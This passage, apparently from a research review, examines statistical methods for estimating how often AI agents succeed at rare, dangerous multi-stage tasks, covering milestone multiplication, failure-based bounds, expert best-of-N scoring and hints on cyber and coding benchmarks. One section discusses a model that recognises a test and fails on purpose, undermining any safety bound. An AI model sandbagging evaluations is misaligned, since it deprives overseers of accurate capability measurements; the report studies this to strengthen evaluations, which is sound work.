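| Edit and rerun a program | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% |
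| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 3 | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | GPT-4o | 3 | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 5 | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 2 | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci number | GPT-4o | 3 | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 2 | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% |
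| Repeated doubling | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% |

The method worked well with strict grading, where the measured rate fell inside the 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. With outcome grading, it fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the staged estimate was too low for all seven. In the scavenger hunt, where the agent had to solve a puzzle in each text file to find the next, the estimate was 39%, but the agent got the final answer in 79% of runs. On the freon task, a calculation about quantities of gas, the estimate was 56% and the measured rate was 91%.

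The measured rates come from only 100 runs, so they could easily be off by four or five points. That could explain the misses on the Collatz and marathon tasks, which were under two points, but not the much larger misses on the scavenger hunt and freon tasks. In both of those tasks, 33 of the 100 runs got the right final answer without a correct series of intermediate answers.

Multiplying the stage success rates therefore seems valid, at least for these tasks. The method accurately estimated how often the agent would succeed by the evaluator's route, but a developer worried about a dangerous capability wants to know how often the agent would succeed by any route.

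However, the test provides little evidence about whether the method works when successes are rare, which is when evaluators need it. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 20% or more, so an evaluator could have measured them by counting successes in whole runs. The one task with a low rate was also the only one the method still got wrong under strict grading.

### Routes that the stages leave out

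Agents left the evaluator's route for several reasons. Sometimes they found another method. The evaluator's route for one maths problem used kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour and never produced the intermediate answer. An agent may also do the steps in a different order. In one of Phuong and colleagues' own tasks, building a product, signing up for an online service is listed before installing a piece of software, but an agent can install the software first.

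A stage may also be unnecessary. One of the ten tasks contained a step with only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier stages still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing the right one. Sometimes the grader did not record a stage that the agent had completed, because the agent did not submit its answer or used the wrong format.

All of these make the estimate too low, which is worse for a warning than making it too high. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow as tasks become more complex. For example, in a large codebase with several bugs, an agent could sensibly start with any of them, so a fixed order would exclude most of the ways to succeed.

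### Prepared states that are too good or too bad

The estimate for the program-editing task was wrong for a different reason. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first stage, all with poor solutions. When the agent continued from these solutions, it almost never passed the second stage, so the overall estimate was 0.1%, compared with a 1% success rate in whole runs. The researchers then reran the second stage from a solution written by a person, and the estimate rose to 4.3%.

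Changing the starting point therefore changed the estimate by a factor of about 40. Judging from these numbers, the agent passed the second stage about 1% of the time when it started from its own work and more than half the time when it started from the human's. It's hard to tell which estimate was more accurate, because the measured 1% is one success in 100 runs. That result is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and both estimates lie in that range.

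For example, suppose half of the runs that pass stage 1 leave tidy work, from which the agent passes stage 2 80% of the time, and the other half leave a mess, from which it passes 10% of the time. The correct value of q₂ is 45%. An evaluator who starts stage 2 from a prepared tidy state will measure 80% and overestimate the end-to-end rate by a factor of 1.8. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2016) analyses splitting when the chance of reaching the next level depends on the state in which a simulation entered the current one.

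Starting runs from the agent's own successes solves the problem in principle, because it gives the right mix of tidy and messy work, but the agent may have too few successes. If 100 runs all continue from the same seven transcripts, they contain much less information than 100 runs with different histories, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. If the agent has never passed the stage, someone has to prepare the starting state by hand.

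A state prepared by hand can also be less favourable than one the agent reaches alone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a single hidden factor decides whether the agent passes every stage. The factor might be whether the agent settles on a good plan at the start. If it finds the plan in one run out of 20 and then always succeeds, its end-to-end success rate is 1/20. But if the evaluator starts a fresh run at each of two stages, the agent has to find the plan each time. The evaluator will measure 1/20 at both stages, multiply the two rates and report 1/400.

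The budget also affects the estimate. An agent that reaches the last stage by itself has already used many of its tokens and has a long transcript to keep track of. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking the Residual* that stages with separate starts may together get more computation than one continuous run. They also point out that prepared states may not fit together. If the agent solves stage 3 in its own way, the state the evaluator prepared for stage 4 may be one it would never have reached.

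### Evidence from newer models

Software benchmarks from 2026 provide some evidence on whether newer models behave differently when they start from prepared states. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on chains of three to five real bugs in the same codebase. The models solved 58.9% of bugs on average when someone else had correctly fixed all the earlier ones, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

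That gap is the wrong comparison for the milestone method, which needs the success rate after the earlier stages have gone well. The 36.5% includes many bugs that a model faced after failing to fix an earlier one, so the gap makes prepared states look more misleading than they are for this purpose. The results for whole chains are more relevant. When each bug started from a correct codebase, the models solved every bug in 20.0% of chains. This is in effect the product of the stage rates, because the models attempted each bug separately. When they worked continuously on their own code, they completed 17.0% of chains, so the prediction was too high by only about 15% of its value.

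Some results differed from the averages. GPT-5.5 completed slightly more chains when it built on its own code, 25% against 23%, in a set-up that summarised its history as it worked. Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix leaves useful context behind, although with 100 chains a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. They kept only chains in which another model could solve most of the bugs from a correct codebase, so the benchmark has few very hard stages.

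*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent wrote the first version of a software feature and then extended its own code over two to ten stages, without learning whether it had passed the earlier ones. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time. They passed 70.2% of the stages that followed a pass, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

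These numbers show why the rates have to be conditional. If these rates held throughout a three-stage feature, the chance of passing all three stages would be 0.627 × 0.702 × 0.702, or 31%. Multiplying the overall pass rates, which mix runs that had passed the earlier stages with runs that had failed them, would give about 63% × 52% × 48%, or 16%, about half the real success rate.

Multiplying the conditional success rates over 3.6 stages, the average length in the benchmark, gives about 25%. The agents produced a feature that passed the final test 28.5% of the time. This comparison is rough because it pools all ten agents and features of different lengths, the final test can pass even if an earlier stage failed, and no prepared states are involved. But it suggests that multiplying conditional rates gives sensible estimates for current agents as well.

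Peng and colleagues report a larger gap in *SWE-Milestone* (2026). Agents scored about 80% or more when they started each stage from a prepared snapshot of the code, but the best score in continuous work was 38%. On one project, an agent's score fell from 93% to 21%. As with the per-bug figures in ChainSWE, the continuous-work scores include stages that came after failures, so they don't show how inaccurate an estimate from multiplying conditional success rates would have been.

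Peng and colleagues want benchmark designers to test this directly. An evaluator would measure the stages and publish the predicted end-to-end rate before running the whole task, then report the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed one. For example, an agent that passes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four in 41% of runs. If it completes all four in only 10%, the logarithm is 1.41, and something about the long run makes the stages harder than they were separately. When Peng and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026, they found no study that had carried out the whole procedure.

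Even this check would work poorly for the rarest successes. If the predicted rate is 0.1%, 100 whole runs will probably all fail whether the prediction is right or ten times too high. Evaluators can test the method only on tasks the agent sometimes completes, and have to hope the method works equally well on tasks the agent never completes.

### Tasks that suit the method

The method is most reliable when the stages have only one sensible order and every attempt that completes a stage ends up in much the same state. For example, one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks asks the agent to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and there is no obvious way to do this other than downloading the software, creating the wallet and then generating an address.

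The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, is an even cleaner case because, with a fixed strategy, the correct position before every move is known in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) therefore tests a system on a random sample of moves and uses the success rate per move to predict the full solution's chance of success and its cost. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks increased.

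When a task has many steps, a tiny error in the measured failure rate can greatly change the estimate of full success. A system that fails one move in a million, with no way to recover, will complete a million moves 37% of the time. If it fails one in 100,000, it will complete them 0.005% of the time. Errors from prepared states compound in the same way on a smaller scale. If each prepared state makes its stage's measured success rate 1.1 times what it should be, the estimate is 1.5 times too high after four stages and 4.6 times too high after 16.

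This is a good reason to use a few broad stages. Most attacks and research projects allow more freedom than a wallet or a puzzle, but they often have points that every route must pass through, such as getting access to a protected machine. An evaluator can define the stages by what the agent has achieved at those points and let it get there by any route. The evaluator can also combine steps that can happen in any order into a single stage. Using fewer stages makes the estimate noisier, but only moderately. In the 0.25% example, a test with four stages has 27 times lower variance than whole runs, compared with 43 times lower for eight stages.

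## What failure at every stage can rule out

If an agent fails every run at every stage, multiplying its measured success rates for the stages gives zero. Its true success rate may be higher, because an agent that fails a stage ten times might still pass it occasionally. But the agent has to pass every stage to complete the task, so failures at every stage can rule out much lower rates of full success than the same number of failed whole runs can. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes a clean sheet.

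They reanalyse results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024 for a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all ten unaided runs at every stage, for a total of 40 failures per model. From these results, Phuong and colleagues calculated with 97.5% confidence that the chance of success in one complete attempt was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have shown only that the chance was below 8.8%, or about 1 in 11, at the same confidence level.

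### Credible bounds and confidence bounds

The 1 in 2,700 figure is a credible bound, which describes what someone should believe after seeing the results, given what they believed before. Phuong and colleagues start by treating all success rates as equally likely. After ten failures at a stage, this implies an average success rate of 1 in 12 for that stage and a 97.5% chance that the rate is below 28%. If all four stages had a success rate of 28%, the rate for the whole task would be 1 in 150. The actual bound is much lower because all four rates are unlikely to be near their upper limits at once.

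A credible bound depends on the starting belief, and this one favors lower overall success rates as the number of stages grows. If the success rates of four stages are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is a 97.5% chance, before any runs, that their product is below 34%. With 16 stages, that limit falls to about 1 in 9,400. An evaluator could therefore get a reassuring bound on a long task mostly by dividing it into many stages.

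A confidence bound comes from a rule that limits how often the evaluator's claims are wrong, and it does not need a starting belief. In the rule Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, the evaluator claims the risk is below some limit only if every run fails. If the true risk is above that limit, the chance that every run fails, making the claim false, must be at most 2.5%.

If the agent passes each stage of the four-stage task with probability p, the chance that it fails all 40 trials is (1 − p)^40, which equals 2.5% when p is 8.8%. The chance of passing all four stages in one complete attempt is then 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. This is the worst case, because if the success rates differed between stages but made 40 failures just as likely, the chance of passing all four would be lower.

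The confidence bound is about six times lower than the credible bound, but it isn't better evidence of safety, because the two bounds mean different things. The confidence bound does not give the probability that this particular agent is below the limit. If a company tested 1,000 agents that were all above the limit, up to about 25 would be expected to fail at every stage, and the company would wrongly claim that each of those was below it. The 2.5% error rate also holds only if the evaluator chooses the stages, the number of runs and the rule before seeing any results.

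### Many attempts, with and without saved progress

An attacker can try more than once, and the risk over many attempts depends on what each failure costs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count stage attempts, where one stage attempt is one try at one stage. Let k be the number of stages, p the chance of passing a stage on one attempt and B the total number of stage attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task is approximately

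B p^k

If it keeps every stage it has passed, the chance is approximately

(B p)^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, so 24 for four stages.

If a failure erases progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can begin at almost any of the B attempts, and each has probability p^k. If progress is saved, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, so there are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed. Doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk in the first case, but in the second it multiplies the risk by about 16 for a four-stage task.

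These approximations hold only when B is large, p is small and the total risk is low. For ten attempts at p = 8.8%, the second formula gives 2.5%, while the exact answer is 0.8%.

An agent that passes each stage 8.8% of the time needs about 45 stage attempts on average to complete all four stages if it keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends it back to the first stage, it needs about 18,000, because after most successes it fails the next stage and loses its progress. Within 100 stage attempts, the agent has a 98% chance of finishing if it keeps its progress and a 0.5% chance if it has to start again.

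If a failure erases all progress, the published failures at every stage show with 97.5% confidence that the total risk stays below 1% for up to 169 stage attempts. If progress is saved, this holds for only up to 10 stage attempts.

The figure of 169 comes from an analytic bound that counts every position where a streak of four successes could end, without accounting for the several attempts an agent uses up when it passes a stage or two before failing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer to check every combination of stage success rates that the record allows, which raised the limit to 185. At 186 attempts, an agent with equal rates at every stage would be slightly above 1%.

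They also varied the size of the record. The table gives the number of stage attempts for which the total risk stays under 1%, using the analytic bound for an agent that starts over.

| Stages | Failures at each stage | Limit if failures erase progress | Limit if progress is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
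| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With four stages and saved progress, an evaluation can cover about as many attacker attempts as the evaluator ran at each stage, so covering thousands of attempts would take thousands of runs per stage. The gap between saved and erased progress is even larger for stricter claims. To show that a million stage attempts have a total risk below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if progress is erased and 16 million if it is saved.

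So the evaluator has to work out what a failure would erase. Code an agent has written stays on the disk, and a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it. But a failure may lock an attacker out of an account, and a failed experiment may use up material that took several earlier steps to make. For a programming task such as "Implement paper", saved progress is probably the more realistic assumption, so the limit of 10 is more relevant than 169.

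Many tasks fall between these two cases because they save progress at some points but not others. If a four-stage task saves progress only at the halfway point, the agent needs two successes in a row to reach that point and two more in a row to finish. When the risk is low and the number of attempts is large, covering 16 times as many attempts requires about twice as many observed failures if no progress is saved, four times as many if it is saved only at the halfway point, and 16 times as many if it is saved after every stage.

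Where progress is saved also affects how to divide test runs among the stages. Suppose an agent must pass three stages in a row before its progress is saved, and then pass one more. A persistent attacker who gets through the first three will almost certainly pass the last one eventually, because they can retry it without repeating the others. The first three stages are therefore the main barrier, and if the attacker has enough attempts, the best test divides nearly all its runs equally among them.

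### Routes and starting points

All these limits assume that the agent must pass the listed stages in order and has no other route to success. If a second route works 5% of the time, the agent's success rate is at least 5%, even after forty failures on the evaluator's route. Højmark and colleagues found that estimates from stages were often too low for this reason, even on tasks chosen to have a fixed sequence. Only whole runs test all the routes together, and a few failed whole runs rule out very little.

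The second assumption is that prepared states are no harder than the states the agent would reach by itself. More precisely, the success rate the evaluator measured at a stage must be at least as high as the agent's chance of passing that stage in real use, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and they stress that the test does not check it.

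If a prepared state is too easy, the agent will pass more often than it should, which can only make the limit higher than necessary. If the state is too hard, the limit may be too low. An agent that has worked through the earlier stages may remember where it put a file or why it rejected an approach, and an agent that starts from a prepared state lacks that knowledge. If the real success rate at each of four stages is twice the rate from prepared states, the chance of passing all four in a row is 16 times as high, and the limit rises from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 1,000.

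The agent may also improve as it goes along. The model still holds if the agent has a memory and changes its approach, as long as its chance of success never rises above the measured rate. An agent that learns from an error message and does better on its second try could break this condition, because fresh runs from a prepared state start without the lessons of earlier failures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on computation changes measured capability, so a larger token budget than the one in the test could also break the condition.

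An evaluator can check the prepared states by asking a skilled person or a stronger model to start from them. A failure is good evidence only if a capable agent would usually have passed. In Kaur's invented example, a dangerous model passes a test 90% of the time and a safe one passes 10% of the time. One failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the safe model would pass 85% of the time, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. If nobody can pass a stage from its prepared state, failures there are almost no evidence about the agent. The check is incomplete because a person may do well from a state that confuses the agent.

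### Causes shared between stages and attempts

The third assumption is that no hidden factor helps the agent at several stages. An agent that passes every stage whenever it finds a good plan, as in the earlier example, breaks this assumption. If it finds the plan with probability r, its chance of completing the task is also r. Multiplying the measured rates for k stages gives r^k instead, which falls further below the true chance with each added stage.

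The confidence rule fails for such an agent as well. Suppose it thinks of a good plan in 2% of runs, and the plan gets it through all four stages. The chance that all 40 fresh runs fail is then 0.98^40, or 45%. In those cases the evaluator would claim that a complete attempt succeeds less than once in 16,600, when the true rate is 1 in 50. The rule should produce false claims at most 2.5% of the time, but for this agent it produces them 45% of the time.

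The risk over many attempts depends on how often the hidden factor changes. Based on the published record, the confidence calculation puts the total risk under 1% for up to 166 complete attempts, each running from the start until the first failure. But if the agent thinks of a new plan each time, its chance of at least one success in 166 attempts is 97%. If the factor stays the same, the risk remains 2% however many attempts the agent makes.

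A model that recognises the test and fails on purpose also gives its failures a shared cause, but one that is present only during testing. Kaur points out that if a single decision to hold back determines all the results, they contain no more information about the model than that decision does. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of deciding to fail every run, for example, it will show no successes at least 10% of the time, however many runs the evaluator adds, so no number of failures would be enough for a claim with a 2.5% error rate.

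Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a similar problem. They often must show that a system almost never fails, using tests of its components in which nothing failed. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) derive an upper limit on the whole system's probability of failure without assuming that the components fail independently. An AI agent passing a stage corresponds to a component failing, so an agent that must pass all four stages is like a system that fails only if all four components fail. For such a system, testing the components separately gives no advantage over testing the whole. Applied to the agent's 40 failures, Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives an upper limit of about 9% on its probability of passing all four stages.

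The large change from 1 in 16,600 comes entirely from dropping the assumption of independence. If an evaluator knows nothing about how two events are related, the chance that both happen can be as high as the smaller of their separate chances. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for basing deployment decisions on test evidence, includes this limit for cases where the dependence is unknown.

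An assessor can take a position between assuming full independence and assuming nothing about dependence by stating how much they doubt independence. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo) does this for a system with two software channels, using the assessor's probability that the dependence between them is "not worse than independence". *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) similarly includes doubts about whether the tests are independent.

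Even a little doubt changes the result a great deal. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 8.8% of the time, and an evaluator is 90% sure that the stages are no more closely linked than independent ones. In the other 10% of cases, the agent might pass all four stages whenever it passes one. The chance of full success could then be as high as

0.9 × 0.006% + 0.1 × 8.8% ≈ 0.9%

or about 1 in 110, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. To get a lower figure, the evaluator would do better to look for shared causes, for example by checking whether agents that pass one stage are unusually good at the next, than to divide the task into more stages. That check needs some successes, so it has to use an easier version of the task or a stronger model.

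## How much help turns failure into success

An evaluator can help an agent with a task and measure how much help it needs to succeed. An agent close to a dangerous capability should need only a little, such as one clue or the answer to one sub-problem, while an agent far from it will fail even with a lot. Like a graded score, this measurement can separate two agents whose end-to-end success rates are both zero. However, it is hard to define how much help counts as a lot.

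### Hints and solved sub-problems

The most direct way to measure how much help a system needs is to give it increasingly strong hints and see which one is enough. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 flaws in web applications and on eight simulated company networks. On the web tasks, an agent starts with only the application's address. The first hint identifies the pages that contain flaws, and the second adds the type of each flaw. On the networks, the first hint is a map and the second is a list of specific weaknesses. With all the hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network tasks.

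Most of the systems improved substantially once they knew which pages to attack. Also knowing the type of flaw helped less, and less consistently. Finding the flaws was therefore a major obstacle. It was not the only one, because GPT-5.5 still failed about two thirds of the web tasks even when given every hint.

More attempts helped GPT-5.5 about as much as the hints did. Without hints, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks, compared with average success rates of 33.0% and 46.3% per attempt with full hints.

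A hint can also give away most of a task. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security agents, cites an early experiment in which an agent exploited 7% of a set of known flaws by itself and 87% when given the public description of each. Whether that agent was close to a dangerous capability depends on the attacker. The 87% figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to exploit known flaws, because they can look up the descriptions, but an attacker hunting for undiscovered flaws has no description to give the agent.

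An evaluator can also solve one stage for the agent and let it attempt the rest. If the agent passes a stage with probability q, solving that stage multiplies the end-to-end success rate by 1/q, as long as the agent does as well on the other stages as it did before. Suppose agent A passes three stages 90%, 5% and 80% of the time, and agent B passes each one 33% of the time. Both complete the whole task in 3.6% of runs. Solving the middle stage raises A to 72%, but solving any one stage raises B only to 11%, because A is held back mainly by the middle stage and B is weak at all three. This doesn't show how soon a new model will pass the stage that holds A back, which may be the hardest part of the task.

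### An expert who picks among the agent's options

The amount of information in a written hint is hard to measure. Phuong and colleagues tried to measure help in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They used their method, expert best-of-N, for stages that the agent could not pass by itself.

1. Whenever it is the agent's turn to act, the model generates N possible messages instead of one.
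2. The evaluator removes duplicates and ranks the rest by how probable each message is according to the model.
3. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first message that they expect to make progress.
4. The agent continues from that message. If it was the i-th on the list, the evaluator records a cost of log₂(i(i+1)) bits.

In information theory, picking out an item with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits. Phuong and colleagues assigned the i-th option a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list and shrink fairly slowly. Picking out the tenth option takes 6.8 bits, whereas it would take 10 if each option had half the probability of the one before.

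Suppose the agent completes a task in three messages, and the expert picks the first option, then the third, then the second.

| Message | Option picked | Cost in bits | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | log₂(1 × 2) = 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3rd | log₂(3 × 4) = 3.58 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 2nd | log₂(2 × 3) = 2.58 | 1/6 |
| Whole task | | 7.17 | 1/144 |

The estimated success rate without help is 2^(−7.17), which is 1/144 or 0.7%.

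The method works on tasks that do not divide neatly into stages, and it can bring out rare behaviour. Suppose only one message in 20 is useful at each of three steps. Without help, the agent would get all three right once in 8,000 runs. An expert who sees 16 options at each step would find a useful one at all three in about 18% of runs.

When expert help also failed, Phuong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write out a human's solution exactly. This is only a lower limit on the real success rate, which could be far higher because the agent could succeed in many other ways.

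### Why trivial steps make an easy task look hard

Expert best-of-N counts choosing the first option on the list as one bit of help, log₂(2), even if almost any option would have worked. Suppose a task has eight steps and 95% of the agent's options are useful at each one. The agent will complete the task 66% of the time, but expert best-of-N cannot give an estimate above (1/2)^8, or 0.4%.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can turn bits of help into reliable success rates. If an easy task needs 2 bits and a hard one needs 10, adding eight trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", brings it to 10 bits as well. The agent still completes the easy task far more often.

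They trace the error to importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Here the correction for each message is p/q, where p is its probability in an unaided run and q is its probability when the expert chooses. If nearly every option is useful, the expert changes little and the correction should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses a correction above 1/2.

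The method can also underestimate the difficulty of a very hard step. With 16 options, the most it can assign to a step is log₂(16 × 17), or 8.1 bits, which corresponds to a 1 in 272 chance of success. If the agent finds the right action only once in 10,000 tries, most runs will fail because the expert has nothing useful to pick. A run that succeeds by luck will make the step look at least 37 times easier than it is.

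Bits may still be useful for comparing models on a single task. An evaluator could subtract one bit per step and look at the remainder, which is 4.17 bits in the three-message example. But if a newer model does in one message what an older one did in five, it would seem to need less help partly because the expert made fewer choices.

### The 2024 comparison and the Expert Completion Ratio

The researchers proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert sees ten options, with duplicates left in, counts how many would make progress and picks the best. The useful share is that step's success rate, and the evaluator multiplies the rates together, as in the milestone method. If eight, two and five of the ten options were useful in the three-message example, the estimate would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 8%, instead of 0.7%.

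They tried both methods on the ten tasks they had used to test the milestone method, with three expert-guided runs per task. They left failed runs out of the average for expert best-of-N, because a success rate of zero would require infinitely many bits. For the Expert Completion Ratio, they counted failed runs as zero. The table compares the estimates with the share of 100 unaided runs that reached the right final answer.

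| Task | Unaided success rate | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a program | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Fibonacci number | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
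| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

Expert best-of-N estimates were too low on every task, by an average of 55 percentage points. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent only has to submit 1, double it, submit the result and so on. The estimated success rate was 0.4%, which is what eight steps at one bit each would produce. This placed the easiest of the ten tasks below the hardest.

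The Expert Completion Ratio did much better, with an average error of 20 points, though it was badly wrong about the freon task. But multiplying the stage success rates gave an average error of 14 points on the same tasks, and no expert had to read the agent's messages. The ratio requires an expert to judge 300 options in a run of 30 messages. The averages also come from only three runs, so one failed run cuts an estimate by about a third.

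One of the Expert Completion Ratio's two doubtful assumptions is that any option the expert does not count as useful is a dead end. If three of ten options are useful, the estimate for that step is 30%, but an agent that notices its mistake and gets one more try would pass 51% of the time. The estimate is therefore too low, and the error will probably grow as agents get better at correcting themselves.

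The method also assumes that all useful options lead to equally good positions. The expert always continues from the best one, so the later success rates come from an unusually promising run, which tends to make the estimate too high. The two errors may not cancel out. As with the milestone method, the ten tasks provide little evidence about rare successes. The researchers advised against basing critical decisions on any of these methods except counting successes in whole runs.

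### Testing what an agent lacks

Having an expert steer every message shows how much help the agent needs, but not what it was missing. Shao and colleagues tried to find out by giving the agent a single message aimed at one suspected problem in their task, in which the agent must find a piece of information and reuse it later.

In 15 early runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information six times and completed the task five times. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. In the transcripts, Flash often kept trying to log in to one service and never explored the web services that led to the information. The researchers suspected that it had not worked out which services were which.

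Their first attempt at a helpful message came too late in the task. They reminded the agent of the information shortly before it had to be used, but both runs got that far in only two of five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, with or without the reminder. So they wrote a hint to give earlier, which identified the web services and the login service but left out where the information was, any passwords and what to do next.

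The main experiment used 92 new versions of the task. The agent attempted each version three times, once with the hint, once with a neutral message of the same length and once with no message. Both messages arrived after the agent's second command. The neutral message served as a control, because any interruption might change what an agent does. It may have made Flash slightly worse, since Flash found the information in 64.7% of runs with the neutral message and 72.9% with no message.

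Technical failures ruined five of the neutral runs, leaving 87 pairs. Flash found the information in 65.5% of the neutral runs and 95.4% of the runs with the hint. Both runs had the same outcome in 55 pairs. In 29 pairs, only the run with the hint found the information, and in three, only the neutral run did. If the hint made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.6 times in a million. The result would have been just as clear if all five missing runs had found the information.

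The hint also raised the share of completed tasks from 64.4% to 94.3%. Across all runs in which Flash found the information, it completed the task 97.6% of the time, so it had lacked little more than a basic fact about its surroundings.

### The same hint on a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same task, messages and scaffold. This time they had 91 usable pairs.

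| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the information, neutral message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the information, hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task, neutral message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task, hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task after finding the information, all runs | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The hint now made the model less likely to find the information. The two runs had different outcomes in 20 pairs, and the neutral run did better in 19 of them. Chance would produce a split that uneven about four times in 100,000. The hint also seemed to reduce the share of completed tasks, but that difference could be due to chance.

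The last row matters more for early warning. Someone who had studied only the older model would have expected a new model to complete almost every run if it reliably found the information. With the neutral message, Gemini 3.7 Flash found it nearly every time but completed fewer tasks than its predecessor. Shao and colleagues did not establish why. The scaffold, which they deliberately left unchanged, may be one cause. It limited each response to 1,024 tokens and ended a run after 12 consecutive formatting errors. These limits suited the older model but may have hurt the newer one.

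An evaluator should therefore diagnose each new model's failures separately. If a developer had added the hint to its standard instructions because it helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would have measured Gemini 3.7 Flash at 31% instead of 44%. Rerunning the old hint is still useful, since that is how the researchers discovered the change, but the evaluator also needs runs without it and runs with a new hint based on the new model's failures. Any claim that a model is "one obstacle away" needs the same caution, because the next model may overcome that obstacle and fail at a different one.

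The other tasks in the study show how easily a test can miss the skill it is meant to measure. In one, agents had to recover after their preferred approach failed, but both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, so there were no failures to explain. Another was meant to show how an agent reacts when it retries an approach and gets a second unclear result, but no agent got one in 20 runs. In a third, which involved finding a secret, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in four of five runs of the short version but only two of five runs of the longer one. The drop doesn't show that it forgot the secret, because it found the secret in all five longer runs and three of them failed at an extra search that the shorter version did not have.

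### Zeros caused by a weak set-up

A hint gives the agent something a real attacker might not have. Other kinds of help only remove handicaps the evaluator has imposed, and an agent that fails because of those handicaps scores a false zero. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limits, they found that too small a budget is one such handicap.

A model can also fail because its scaffold is poor. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 87.8% of multiple-choice questions about hacking exercises but solved only 19.5% of the exercises themselves. With a tool that looked up relevant material, GPT-4o solved 36.5%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the same tool may help a current one by a different amount.

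Evaluators can look for such problems by changing one part of the set-up at a time and reading the agent's transcripts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes varied the instructions and removed individual tools. They also checked transcripts for faulty test environments, badly formed commands, and agents that declared a task impossible and gave up.

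A model that gives up can score far below its ability. Kang and colleagues found that MiMo-V2.6-Pro more than doubled its ExploitBench score with a scaffold that kept it from quitting. They also tested a second open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a simpler scaffold that only prompted the model to continue each time it stopped and summarised the history when it grew too long. The table shows the share of flags that each model earned in at least one of three runs, on the 21 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten.

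| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
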